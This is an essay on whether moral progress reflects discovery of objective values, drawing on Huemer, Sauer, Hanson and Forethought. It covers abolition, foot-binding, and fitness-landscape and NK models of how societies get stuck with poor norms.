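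Another possible explanation is that people become more liberal when they are rich and safe, much as Hanson supposes that farmer values weakened with industry. Huemer objects that the aristocrats of the past were rich and safe but often oppressed everyone else. Hanson's blog post *Testing Moral Progress* suggests the reply that a society's wealth can have different effects from a person's. Rich people save more than their poorer neighbours, but rich societies don't save more than poor ones. Rich societies have far fewer children, even though rich and poor people within a society have about the same number. So national wealth could make a whole population more liberal even though rich aristocrats were illiberal. Hanson thinks wealth fits the evidence much better than slow moral learning does, and doubts that values vary less today than they did thousands of years ago.

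The timing is also hard for Huemer to explain. Sauer (2023), in *Moral Teleology*, points out that people have been able to reason for a very long time, and that influential people have long argued against prejudice, yet much of the change happened in the last three centuries. Sauer prefers an explanation from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in which the medieval Church's marriage rules broke up large kin groups and gradually made people more individualistic and more willing to cooperate with strangers. Huemer could answer that small corrections take time to accumulate, but that alone would not explain why they accelerated when they did.

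If people came to respect outsiders by reasoning, they must at some point have accepted that there is no morally relevant difference between outsiders and members of their own group. Realists can fairly ask their critics what led people to accept this. Huemer thinks that it was a moral insight, since logic alone does not require it. Sauer replies that ordinary facts can explain much of it. People who say that their neighbours matter because they can think and suffer can discover that foreigners think and suffer too, and must then include foreigners if they want to be consistent. This explains a good deal of moral reform, but it relies on people already caring about thought and suffering.

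### Was the abolition of slavery a discovery?

The abolition of slavery is a useful test because slavery was very profitable and most people today consider it obviously wrong. Aristotle regarded capturing slaves as a kind of hunting, and the Book of Exodus sets out how severely an owner may beat a slave. Slavery is now illegal in every country.

Huemer explains the abolition of slavery by arguing that moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, and that people tend to abolish what they believe is seriously unjust. Since slavery is seriously unjust, people were likely to recognise this eventually and abolish it. He does not claim that the injustice of slavery physically caused its end. His explanation depends mostly on the claim that moral beliefs tend to become more accurate. Abolition cannot provide much independent support for that claim if the claim is also needed to explain abolition.

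Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain turned against slavery as its Caribbean plantations declined and industrialists came to prefer free trade to protecting colonial sugar. Seymour Drescher disputed the decline in *Econocide* (1977), using trade figures to argue that the plantations were still valuable and growing when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. If Drescher is right, Britain acted against its economic interests. Parliament later agreed to pay slave owners £20 million in compensation, then a huge sum, which also suggests that slavery had not simply stopped being profitable.

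That leaves room for moral conviction but does not make abolition inevitable. In *Moral Capital* (2006), Christopher Leslie Brown argues that many people in Britain disliked slavery long before anyone organised against it. In his account, the American Revolution turned that dislike into a movement. It led the British to question the moral standing of their empire, and opposing slavery became a way to win moral prestige. Had the war gone differently or never happened, the movement might have come much later or taken another form. Enslaved people also forced the issue, most dramatically in the revolt that began in 1791 in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti.

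The fact that every country eventually abolished slavery is weaker evidence that societies find the right values than it seems. In the Forethought essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse note that many countries did so under pressure from Britain. Agreement that a dominant naval power secured through bribes, threats or persuasion mostly reflects that power's influence, so it is weaker evidence than a hundred countries reaching the same conclusion independently.

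The best explanation probably combines these accounts. Drescher's evidence makes it hard to believe that economic interest was enough, and moral arguments gave campaigners a reason to act. Political accidents and British power affected when they won and how far their victory spread. This history doesn't settle whether the campaigners had discovered an objective truth. But if abolition depended on a lost war and a powerful navy, a society could keep a terrible practice for a very long time, even when good arguments against it were widely available.

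### Does moral progress need moral facts?

Sauer thinks that moral progress is real and that social change tends towards it, but denies that this requires objective moral facts. One opposing argument is that such facts helped to cause the progress. A more modest one is that we need them to make sense of calling a change an improvement.

Things can improve without getting closer to a truth, however. Wheels, for example, have become stronger and smoother since prehistory. The philosopher Philip Kitcher has suggested that morality is also a kind of tool, which helps people live together by making up for the limits of their altruism. On this view, moral progress means that morality does this better.

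The usual objection to Kitcher's view is that better treatment of those with little to offer or withhold, such as infants, severely disabled people and animals, seems to be progress even if it does nothing for cooperation. Sauer answers that parents and other relatives will campaign for infants and disabled people. This answer works less well for animals, which have no human relatives to campaign for them. A related proposal is that progress consists in solving problems. But forced sterilisation would end teenage pregnancy and should not count as progress, so we already need values that tell us which solutions are acceptable.

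Sauer ultimately argues, more radically, that there is no moral convergence for realists to explain, because people agreed on the basics all along. Almost everywhere, people think pain is bad, cooperation is good and cheats deserve punishment. Sauer cites a study of ethnographic records from 60 societies as evidence that people widely approve of helping relatives, returning favours, dividing things fairly and other forms of cooperation. Many apparent moral disagreements turn out to be about facts, and the one between Assadi's socialist and conservative may be an example.

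Sauer adds that if realism were true, we should expect the opposite. In physics, a few experts know things that most people have never heard of. If there were objective moral facts to discover, moral experts should likewise have found some that surprise everyone else, but they seem to have found very few.

This counts against the idea that history began with moral chaos, but it proves less than it might seem to. A slave owner and an abolitionist could both disapprove of cheating yet disagree completely about whether a slave can be cheated. Some of that disagreement came from factual errors, such as false beliefs about race, but probably not all of it. Realists can also say that some moral truths are easy to see, so experts have no special advantage. But selection also predicts widespread approval of cooperation, so agreement on the basics may show only that people have similar ancestors and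 have faced similar problems.

### Would future societies agree on what is right?

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether most people with power would eventually understand what makes the future good and be strongly motivated to bring it about. They call this "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence". All three conditions are necessary. Widespread agreement on the wrong values would not help, and neither would correct values that only a few powerless people held or that nobody acted on.

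The motivation MacAskill and Moorhouse have in mind is a desire to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Suppose two people give money to a library, and both think it is the best use of the money. One would switch to a clinic on learning that it did more good, while the other would keep giving to the library out of love for it. Only the first has the motivation they mean. They also set aside, at first, events that would prevent a good outcome whatever people wanted, such as extinction, an early lock-in of values, or competition that leaves no one in control of the future.

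People today agree about a great deal, including the value of health, wealth and freedom. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is weak evidence that people will agree in the future, because these goods are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied desires matter will both want to cure malaria. Once they have the technology to reshape human life, the first may aim for undisturbed bliss and the second for lives full of ambitions and achievements, and each might regard the other's ideal as a waste.

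Some agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the United States government pushed it to stop. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. People also haven't thought very hard about their values yet. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare them to walkers who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions and are still close together after 10 metres, but may be very far apart after 100 miles.

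They treat past moral progress similarly. We should expect our own values to look better to us than those of the past, because the history that produced modern values also produced the people judging them. If liberal values spread because they suited industrial economies, they might not survive a change in the economy. A different country might also have industrialised first and spread different values. *Should we expect moral convergence?*, a set of unsigned early notes, calls it "power convergence" when many civilisations end up with similar values because those values bring wealth, technology or population, whether or not they are right.

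Progress has also been uneven. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 it killed more than 70 billion land animals a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that many past reforms succeeded because the people who suffered could protest, strike and persuade. Farmed animals and people who do not yet exist cannot do this. Digital minds designed to enjoy being servants would not complain either, even if their servitude was wrong. So societies may not be able to rely on victims to challenge some of the most important future injustices.

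Future people may be wiser and richer, which could help them find the right values. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers that reason about ethics better than any human, and these could correct many factual and logical errors. But people choose their advisers, and politicians rarely hire someone to challenge their basic values. Extra wealth might make people more generous, since most can usefully spend only so much on themselves. So far the effect looks small. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of the roughly $800 billion that their $16 trillion in wealth would earn at a 5% return. People who care about the distant future may also save more and have more children, so their values could spread. But patient people can be selfish or mistaken, and the most important decisions may come before they have gained much influence.

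According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, people would be more likely to agree about values if some were objectively right, but that would not make them likely to act on what they learn. They think the correct moral view would probably seem strange to most people and might demand large sacrifices. If moral beliefs automatically motivate people, some may avoid learning truths that would force them to give up what they want, just as some avoid conversations about charity. If moral beliefs do not automatically motivate people, some may accept the truth without acting on it.

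This argument depends heavily on how strange the moral truth is. If Huemer is right that liberalism is close to correct, much of that truth is already familiar and popular. The argument is stronger for questions that liberalism leaves open, such as how many people there should be or what kinds of minds to create, and present opinion gives the least guidance on those questions.

If there are no objective values, the main obstacle is that people have no common set of values to converge on. On a simple subjective account, an accurate view of the good is one that matches your own preferences, and a whole society is unlikely to adopt your preferences. A more careful subjectivist will appeal to what people would want after ideal reflection. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that people would also have to agree on how to reflect, for example on how much to trust their first reactions and how far to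 let an argument change their initial views. An objective standard for settling those questions would be much like the moral facts that subjectivists reject. If each person settles them by their own preferences, different people will probably reach different conclusions.

Even two people who came to believe that only pleasure matters would need to agree on which of countless possible experiences were the most pleasant. MacAskill and Moorhouse set this demanding standard because they think small differences in values could eliminate most of the future's potential value. They therefore put more hope in bargaining between people with different values than in agreement. By a less demanding standard, subjectivists have more reason for optimism, since people who never agree on the ideal future might still agree to abolish torture and hunger.

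## If values are subjective, what makes an evolved set of values poor?

A realist can say that a society is stuck with bad values much as it can be stuck with bad medicine, because there is a right answer and the society hasn't found it. Subjectivists can't say this, because they think value depends on someone's attitudes, and the people who are stuck may be happy with theirs.

Imagine a valley, thousands of years from now, where everyone is healthy and well fed. The elders pick one child in ten at birth to serve the rest, and the servants grow up proud of their role. Music died out long ago because it took time from work, and nobody misses it. Most people today would feel that something had gone wrong, but nobody in the valley would agree. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) points out that future people might even engineer their own and their children's preferences so that they feel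 highly satisfied with circumstances far worse than they could have had.

A subjectivist who wants to call the valley's values poor needs a standard to judge them by. That standard could be what we value now, what people would value after ideal reflection, or what keeps a lineage going.

### Our present values

The simplest answer is that the valley's values are poor because they conflict with ours. Subjectivists don't have to defer to the people they are judging. If you care that no child is raised to be a servant, you can care about the children in the valley too, whether or not they mind being servants.

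However, by this standard, almost any change in terminal values makes things worse, and ancient people would judge our values to be poor. Lantz, in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, paraphrases a conversation in which Hanson lists what they would dislike about us. We have abandoned their gods, we talk back to our elders, and we care more about romance than about duty to our families.

People alive today don't agree with one another either, so "our values" is not a single standard. Forethought describes how the present looks like a moral catastrophe from many points of view. Opponents of abortion see more than 70 million abortions a year, cosmopolitans see millions of children dying of preventable diseases, and conservatives see marriage and birth rates falling.

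Even one person's values can change. *Choosing for Changing Selves I* discusses what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls personally transformative experiences, which change a person's values. Someone who doesn't much care about children might care about little else after having one. It isn't obvious that we should judge the change by the values they had beforehand.

It is also hard to know what our present values are. Hanson pressed this point in a recorded conversation with the AI researcher Katja Grace. Lantz's account condenses it, so the wording may not be theirs. If you like a particular song, you might not mind it disappearing as long as people still liked hip hop. You might not mind losing hip hop if there were still music, or even losing music if people enjoyed something similarly complex, difficult and expressive. Hanson asks where you would stop, and is bothered that there is no principle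 for deciding. Grace answers that you have a reason to preserve whatever you do value.

 

Grace's answer works well for people who know what they value. You don't need a principle to justify wanting a song you love to survive, and you can love both the song and music in general. A commenter on Grace's post about the conversation, *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*, similarly objects that human values being changeable is no argument against the ones we hold now. But Grace's answer doesn't help people work out what they value. Hanson notes that past choices reveal little about how we would value options very different from any we have faced, and nobody has had to choose between music and its successor.

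We can still be confident about some cases. Grace is sure that a world where nothing happens except a number growing in a ledger would lack whatever she cares about, even though she isn't sure what that is. Similarly, we might be sure that the valley has lost something important without knowing exactly how much change would be too much.

### What people would value after reflection

The more careful forms of subjectivism described earlier don't treat today's opinions as final, because they appeal to what people would value on reflection. Bostrom mentions dispositional theories of value, such as the philosopher David Lewis's. Roughly, Lewis held that something is valuable if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, and that to value something is to want to want it.

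This standard can show that contented people have poor values. Suppose everyone in the valley believes that the servants cannot learn to read. If that is false, and people would reject the custom once they found out, the custom is poor by their own standards, even though nobody complains.

It can also justify some past changes. In another conversation that Lantz paraphrases, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz tells Hanson that most people from the past would, on reflection, endorse most of our values, including our rejection of slavery. Someone who worshipped Apollo for practical benefits would be fine with stopping once they learned there weren't any. Hanson replies that people did not hold many of their attitudes to family, war and death for practical reasons, so learning new facts might not change those attitudes.

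Hanson and the philosopher Agnes Callard discuss a deeper problem in *Can We Change Values?*, an episode of their podcast Minds Almost Meeting. Callard gives the example of loving to buy dresses but also wanting space in the bedroom. Reflection can reveal the conflict, but you need a further value to decide which desire should give way, and you aren't questioning that further value. Hanson answers that beliefs are similar, since we always rely on some to test others. Callard thinks there is still a difference, because to doubt a belief is to ask whether it is true, and we can't ask that about a motivation.

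Street's point about starting points therefore applies to the valley too. If its values fit together and don't depend on factual mistakes, careful thought may leave them unchanged.

It also matters when people reflect. Bostrom suggests that people about to modify their own minds could make a "safety pact" letting agents they trust reverse any change they would not have approved of beforehand. This would protect people from drifting into values they would once have hated, but it would also have let a slave trader arrange in advance to have a change of heart undone. If the later self decides instead, anyone who has been engineered to be content will approve of the change.

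Some proposals try to combine everyone's reflection. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want in common if they knew more and thought faster. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* describes it as the long-standing proposal for defining the human values that AI systems should learn. The proposal gives little guidance where people's wishes would still conflict.

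A subjectivist's most defensible option is probably to ask what we would value after reflection, and to accept that people in the valley might reach a different answer. Calling their values poor would then mean poor by our considered standards. That is less than a realist wants, but it gives us a reason not to let our own society turn into the valley. Another commenter on Grace's post hopes that we will learn to judge particular changes in values before they happen, and thinks this is worth waiting more than ten years for, since there may be a billion years ahead.

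### The survival of a lineage

Hanson offers a standard that seems to avoid the question of whose attitudes count. In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson addresses people who don't care whether their behaviour is maladaptive as long as it achieves their other goals. The reply is that "maladaptive lineages go away", so a lineage has to be adaptive if it is to achieve anything in the long term. *The Biggest Innovations Are Adaptive* gives a more general version of the argument:

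1. A goal can be promoted far into the future only if there are creatures then who hold it.
2. Those creatures will exist only if they are adaptive enough relative to their competitors.
3. So anyone who wants to promote a goal far into the future needs to be adaptive enough.

Even a small disadvantage compounds over generations. Suppose that half of a population holds some value, that children always keep their parents' values, and that holders have 10% fewer children than everyone else. After 40 generations, or about 1,000 years, only about 1.5% of the population will hold it. Hanson thinks the argument is urgent because selection no longer does enough to keep modern norms adaptive.

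This is mostly right as advice about means. A religious order that cares for the sick will die out if its members have no children and attract no recruits, so members who want the work to continue need to find successors. But the order only needs to be adaptive enough to survive, which may leave it plenty of room to do things that don't help it spread.

The first step also has exceptions. Some achievements last even if no successors share the original goal. Smallpox would stay eradicated even if future people cared much less about global health, provided nobody brought it back. People may also rediscover a goal after everyone who held it has died.

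The argument fails as a claim about what is good. Suppose the religious order survives by turning its hospitals into luxury hotels. Its lineage continues, but it has lost the goal that gave its members a reason to want successors. A commenter on Hanson's *More On Evolved Values* makes a similar point by asking what we want to reproduce, since you wouldn't be happy to have a million "children" if they were mindless frogs. You need some other value to determine which successors count as yours.

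Bostrom argues that being fitter doesn't make beings more worthy of the world's resources. If a plague killed all the mammals, it would have proved fitter than they were, but that outcome would not be good. Similarly, if the valley lasted for a million years, that wouldn't make its values good.

A subjectivist could still use survival as the standard if it were what people ultimately cared about, but for most people it isn't. Bostrom notes that anyone who wanted as many offspring as possible would probably do best to donate sperm or eggs, but few people do. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* also observes that people regularly trade off genetic fitness against other things they value.

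In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson predicted that with enough further evolution, our descendants would know that they simply value having more descendants. He later partly retracted this, comparing the conscious mind to a press secretary, whose job is to make a good impression. Future people might therefore profess values more like ours, which help them win allies, even if another part of their minds aimed at long-term influence. If they did care only about having descendants, survival would be the right standard for them on a subjective account, but still not for us.

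Hanson accepts that people can decline to compete and be content to pursue their present values with the resources they have. The downside is that people like them will make up a declining share of the future. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what they value.

### How much does a near miss cost?

If a society gets stuck with values close to the ones we would endorse on reflection, the loss could be small or nearly total. Forethought calls a moral view "easygoing" if a wide range of futures come close to the best one we could realistically achieve, and "fussy" if only a narrow range do. Hanson's question about music shows the difference. Someone who cares only about one song loses everything when people forget it, but someone who would be happy with anything like music probably loses very little.

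Forethought measures futures on a scale where extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1. A future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as a coin toss between those two, and any future worth more than that is "mostly great". The essay describes a "common-sense utopia", in which 100 billion happy people live in freedom and peace with very little suffering. Intuitively, this seems mostly great.

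But a single flaw in a society's values could prevent most of the good it might have achieved, even if it made no one unhappy. If it is better for more happy people to exist, a society confined to one solar system achieves very little compared with one that fills billions of galaxies. A society could also choose undisturbed bliss when achievement matters more, or the reverse.

Forethought illustrates this with a simple model in which the value of the future is a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity:

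V = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_N

Each factor lies between 0 and 1, and the factors are multiplied together, so a low score on one can ruin a future that scores well on all the others. Moderate shortfalls on many factors can do the same. A society that scores 0.7 on each of ten factors achieves only 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03, of the best possible value. The table compares multiplying the factors with averaging them.

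| Scores on ten factors | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| All 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| All 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| All 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| Nine at 1 and one at 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.10 |

Forethought also considers a case where each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. With five factors, the expected value is about 0.03. A future at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48, while one at the 75th percentile scores 0.034. So three-quarters of futures would score less than about 7% of what the 99.9th-percentile future does.

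These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. Societies that get one thing right may be more likely to get others right. If all five factors always had the same score, the expected value would be 1/6, or about 0.17, more than five times as high. The number of factors is also somewhat arbitrary, and splitting freedom into freedom of speech and freedom of movement could lower the same future's score. The model shows how a few flaws could greatly reduce a future's value, but it doesn't establish that they would.

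Forethought argues more systematically that most plausible moral views are fussy. On some views, value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so even an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. How people used those resources would also matter, since the best uses may be far better than typical ones. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is suggestive, but intensity isn't the same as value.

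Other views put a ceiling on how much value humanity can add. How easy these views are to satisfy depends largely on how they treat bad things. Suppose that good and bad things count separately, and that one solar system of happy people is enough to get halfway to the ceiling. One solar system of misery would then take away just as much, so a civilisation with 10 billion trillion stars could fail to be mostly great even if it were perfect everywhere else.

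A view can avoid this by subtracting the bad from the good before applying the ceiling, but doing so also has strange results. If happiness and misery exactly cancelled out across millions of galaxies, that future would be no better than extinction, yet adding one happy solar system would make it mostly great. Forethought concludes that easygoing views are probably wrong.

This conclusion is less secure if values are subjective. Forethought acknowledges that the view that value is proportional to resources can seem fanatical. It implies that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people would reject this even after long reflection. A realist could say they are mistaken, but for a subjectivist, their considered reaction is evidence about what is valuable. Some people may also find they can't rank certain futures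 against each other, and Forethought mostly sets such views aside.

### Futures worse than nothing

The simple model multiplies numbers between 0 and 1, so the result can never be negative and no future can be worse than extinction. This leaves out some of the most important possibilities, such as a civilisation creating enormous numbers of minds that suffer, or spreading wild animals with miserable lives to other planets. It would be better if a civilisation whose values led it to do this stayed small.

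Letting the factors be negative doesn't fix the model, because the product of two negative factors is positive. A society that scored −0.5 on both happiness and freedom would get +0.25 for the two combined. It makes more sense to count the harms separately and subtract them.

Elsewhere in the essay, Forethought does allow for futures worse than extinction, and compares a cautious option with an ambitious one. The cautious option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious option has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The table shows the expected value of each option if dystopia means the worst feasible future.

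| Moral view | Value of common-sense utopia | Value of dystopia | Cautious option | Ambitious option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on good or bad | 0.0001 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Limits on both | 0.8 | −1 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Limit on good only | 0.8 | −10,000 | 0.77 | −999.3 |

The figures for the value of each future are only illustrative, but the result depends heavily on the worst cases. If there is a limit to how good the future can be but not to how bad, even a small chance of terrible values can outweigh a large chance of excellent ones. Someone who holds this view should care much more about keeping society away from terrible values than about moving it from good values to the best.

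## How can evolving values get stuck at a low local peak?

A society can keep poor values for a very long time even if other values would be better and make it more successful. Biologists often explain this kind of trap with a fitness landscape, an idea the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced in 1932.

### Wright's fitness landscape

Possible sets of norms, like possible sets of genes, can be pictured as points on a map. Neighbouring points differ in one norm, and the height of the land at each point is the fitness of that set. A fitter set one step away spreads and moves the population uphill, while a less fit one dies out. The population therefore stops at the first point from which every step leads down, which may be the top of a low hill far from the highest mountain. *How to Break Through the Ceiling of Scientific Progress?* explains that selection itself then keeps the population there,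 because it eliminates any variant that starts down the slope.

Fogarty and Hoyle (2026), in *The evolutionary accessibility of cultural fitness landscapes*, draw a map of this kind for cassava, a poisonous root. They consider four ways of treating it and measure fitness by how much cyanide each combination removes. Peeling removes about half, boiling removes 45% of what is left, and a day's soaking removes 31%. They assume that grating does nothing by itself but makes soaking work better, so a community benefits from grating only if it already soaks its cassava. People could adopt the four treatments in 24 orders, but only the 12 in which they adopt soaking before grating make the food safer at every step. This landscape has one peak, so a community that keeps making improvements will eventually reach it.

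Other norms can interact in ways that create more than one peak. Suppose a farming village could adopt either or both of two norms. One is to lend grain to strangers. The other is debt bondage, which forces people who can't repay a debt to work for the lender. Lending alone hurts the village, because many borrowers never come back. Debt bondage alone also hurts it, because there are few debtors and guarding them costs more than their work is worth. But the two norms together make the village rich, since lenders nearly always get back either their grain or a labourer. This table gives the village's fitness in each case:

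| Fitness | No debt bondage | Debt bondage |
|---|---|---|
| No lending to strangers | 5 | 3 |
| Lending to strangers | 3 | 9 |

If a village with neither norm starts lending, its fitness falls from 5 to 3, and it loses ground to its neighbours until it stops lending. The same happens if it adopts only debt bondage. The village is at a local peak, even though adopting both norms would raise its fitness to 9.

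Now suppose we rate how good each version of the village is, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Moral worth | No debt bondage | Debt bondage |
|---|---|---|
| No lending to strangers | 6 | 4 |
| Lending to strangers | 7 | 2 |

Lending without debt bondage is morally best, because it feeds hungry strangers and forces nobody to work. But it isn't a fitness peak, so it won't last. The village with neither norm is morally almost as good. Moving it to the higher peak, where the village has both norms, would raise its fitness by 80% but cut its moral worth by two-thirds. If a fair court collected debts instead, the fitness figures could be the same, and the village with both lending and the court might also be the kindest. Being stuck at a low fitness peak is bad only if the peaks beyond it are morally better.

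The trap also depends on people changing one norm at a time. A village that adopted both norms at once would go from 5 to 9. Fogarty and Hoyle point out that people can also divide a problem into parts, work on each part separately and combine the results. In their simulations this often helped, provided people tried enough ways of dividing the problem. A technology with seven components can be divided in 877 ways. Trying ten of these at random worked better than working on the whole technology at once, but trying two, four or six worked worse. Dividing a problem can also hide the solution, because villagers who tested lending and debt bondage separately would reject both.

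### Norms that pay only if others share them

Many norms are useful only if other people follow them too. Suppose traders in a region treat a deal as binding if both sides swear an oath, and under a new norm both sides would sign a contract instead. Two traders who rely on oaths earn 1 from a deal, while two who rely on contracts earn 2 because contracts prevent more disputes. Traders who follow different norms can't agree on terms and earn 0.

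If traders meet at random and a share p of them use contracts, a contract user earns 2p on average and an oath user earns 1 − p. The new norm does better only if:

2p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/3

If 30% of traders use contracts, they earn 0.6 on average while oath users earn 0.7, so people go back to oaths. If 40% use contracts, they earn 0.8 and oath users earn 0.6, so contracts spread until everyone uses them. The valley between the two peaks is the drop in traders' average income, which falls from 1 to 0.67 when a third have switched and doesn't return to 1 until two-thirds have. Even if every trader knows that contracts are better, each may still have good reason not to switch first.

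Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, uses the example of which side of the road people drive on. Sweden drove on the left, and visitors from the rest of continental Europe kept causing accidents. Swedes could not have switched one at a time, so the government moved everyone to the right at the same moment in 1967. In Pakistan, where people drive on the left, a local religious party told the pious to drive on the right. It withdrew the order within two weeks, after several serious accidents.

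A new norm can spread even when its users are below the threshold, if they deal mostly with one another. Suppose a few traders use contracts and make more than half of their deals among themselves. They earn more than 1 on average, while the oath users around them earn about 1, so the use of contracts can survive and grow. It would have died out if the same traders had met people at random.

Organisations face similar problems. *Managing Cultural Evolution in Rugged Adaptive Landscapes* (Wilson, 2021) gives the example of 311, a telephone number for reporting potholes and other minor issues, which Massachusetts let all its towns use. The service worked only if several people and organisations in a town coordinated, and in most towns they didn't.

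### How punishment protects arbitrary norms

Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, showed that punishment can hold almost any norm in place, even one that benefits nobody. Suppose custom requires everyone in a town to fast for ten days a year, which costs each person 10 units of income. Anyone who breaks the fast faces a boycott that costs them 30, and taking part in boycotts costs everyone else 1. A person who keeps the custom loses 11 and a person who breaks it loses 30, so people keep it. The custom's purpose doesn't affect this calculation, so the same penalties could enforce a duty to repair the sea wall or to shun left-handed people.

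Boycotts burden those who take part, so people might keep the fast but leave the punishing to others. Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that punishers provide a public good, so those who obey but never punish can take advantage of them. Boyd and Richerson's solution is to punish those who fail to punish, too. A shopkeeper who went on serving someone who had broken the fast would then save 1 but lose 30. Punishers also lose little once nearly everyone obeys, because there are few offenders left. And people don't always calculate in this way, since they punish others even in encounters that will never be repeated, as Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) note in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*.

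A norm like this can last for centuries and then collapse quickly. If the damage from a boycott is proportional to the share of the town that joins it, the fast stops being worth keeping once that share falls below about 37%. Until then, a lone reformer who gives up the fast will be worse off, however sensible the reform. Norms about private thoughts are harder to enforce this way, because neighbours can punish only what they can detect.

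*Climate change adaptation and the back of the invisible hand* emphasises that selection can reach stable outcomes that are worse for everyone than some alternative. So a custom's survival for a thousand years doesn't show that it does any good.

### Kauffman's NK model

A real moral code has many more than two norms. The biologist Stuart Kauffman's NK model shows how the number of peaks depends on how closely the parts of a system are connected. The system has N traits, each either present or absent. Each trait's contribution to fitness depends on its own state and the states of K other traits. In the standard version, described in *Where are Bottlenecks in NK Fitness Landscapes?* (2007), the contributions are random numbers between 0 and 1, and overall fitness is their average.

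If K is 0, each trait has one state that is better regardless of the other traits. There is only one peak, and a society can reach it by improving its norms one at a time in any order. A code chosen at random will have about half its traits in the worse state, so reaching the peak takes about N/2 steps.

If K is N − 1, every trait depends on all the others. Changing one trait replaces every contribution with a new random number, so a code's fitness tells us nothing about the fitness of its neighbours. *Evolutionary accessibility of modular fitness landscapes* (2013) gives a simple way to work out how many peaks to expect. Each code has N neighbours and is a peak if it is fitter than all of them. Any of these N + 1 codes is equally likely to be the fittest, so the chance is 1/(N + 1). There are 2^N possible codes, so the expected number of peaks is:

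2^N / (N + 1)

With 10 traits, this is 1,024/11, or about 93. The next table shows what happens as the number of traits grows. A peak is the best of N + 1 random codes, so we can estimate its average height.

| Traits (N) | Possible codes | Expected peaks | Average height of a peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 5 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 93 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 49,932 | 0.62 |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 0.57 |

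As the number of traits increases, the fitness of a typical peak falls towards 0.5, the average for all codes. This happens because the average of many random numbers is usually very close to 0.5, and a code only has to be fitter than its N neighbours to be a peak. The highest peak stays at about 0.8, but a population is unlikely to find it among so many others. *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* calls this decline in typical peaks the "complexity catastrophe".

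Climbs are also short, because each improvement roughly halves the number of fitter codes, and a population soon has no fitter neighbour to move to. Fogarty and Hoyle explain why a direct route to the best code is unlikely. A society that starts with none of 10 traits and needs all of them could adopt them in about 3.6 million orders, and each order has a 1 in 3.6 million chance of raising fitness at every step. On average, then, one order works, and in many landscapes none does.

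If moral codes were like this, tightly connected values would be hard to improve gradually, while a society whose norms were more independent could fix them one at a time. Suppose a society's rules about marriage, inheritance, religion and honour all depend on one another. Letting daughters inherit land might break up farms, weaken alliances between families and leave nobody to pay for the ancestors' rites. Reforms like this would fail for reasons that have little to do with their own merits. The society would probably stop at a mediocre peak, and which one would depend heavily on where it began. If fitness also had nothing to do with goodness, the peaks would be no better morally, on average, than codes picked at random.

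Real norms are not random, though, and most probably depend on some of the others but not all. When K is small, the highest peaks tend to be close together, so a population that reaches one good peak may not be far from a better one. *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes* (2017) reports that the number of peaks also depends on which traits interact with which. Early simulations had suggested that N and K almost entirely determined it. Fogarty and Hoyle acknowledge that researchers have yet to establish what cultural landscapes look like. The model gives a clear reason to expect closely connected values to get stuck, but nobody knows how closely connected real values are.

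### Was foot-binding a trap?

Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for about a thousand years. They bent a young girl's smaller toes under the foot and wrapped it tightly so that it would stay about four inches long. Binding was extremely painful, could cause gangrene, and may have killed one girl in ten. By 1835 the custom affected between 50% and 80% of women, depending on the area. The Manchu emperors tried and failed to abolish it in 1665 and 1847. Then the custom ended within a few decades. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, the share of girls with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919.

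Mackie argues that foot-binding was a bad convention that no family could abandon on its own. Parents believed that a girl with natural feet would not find a respectable husband, so even those who hated the practice continued it. On this account, it began as a way for emperors to keep their many consorts faithful, then spread down the social scale as families competed to marry their daughters to richer men. Mackie compares this to a theatre in which the front row stands up and everyone behind has to stand as well. Long after the front row has left, people are still standing because anyone who sat down alone would see nothing.

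False beliefs made the convention harder to escape. People thought binding was good for health and fertility, and that women with natural feet would be unfaithful. Mackie calls this a "belief trap" because a family could test such beliefs only by risking a daughter's future.

The campaign against foot-binding seems well designed for this kind of problem. Reformers told people that no other country bound women's feet and explained the advantages of natural feet. They also asked parents to pledge not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Like the traders who dealt mostly with one another, families that took the pledge could rely on finding matches among themselves. Missionaries founded the first pledge society in 1874, and a Chinese society founded in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members. Mackie doubts that general modernisation explains the change, because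 other features of marriage changed much later. In one urban survey, for example, parents had chosen the partner in 54% of marriages between 1900 and 1938.

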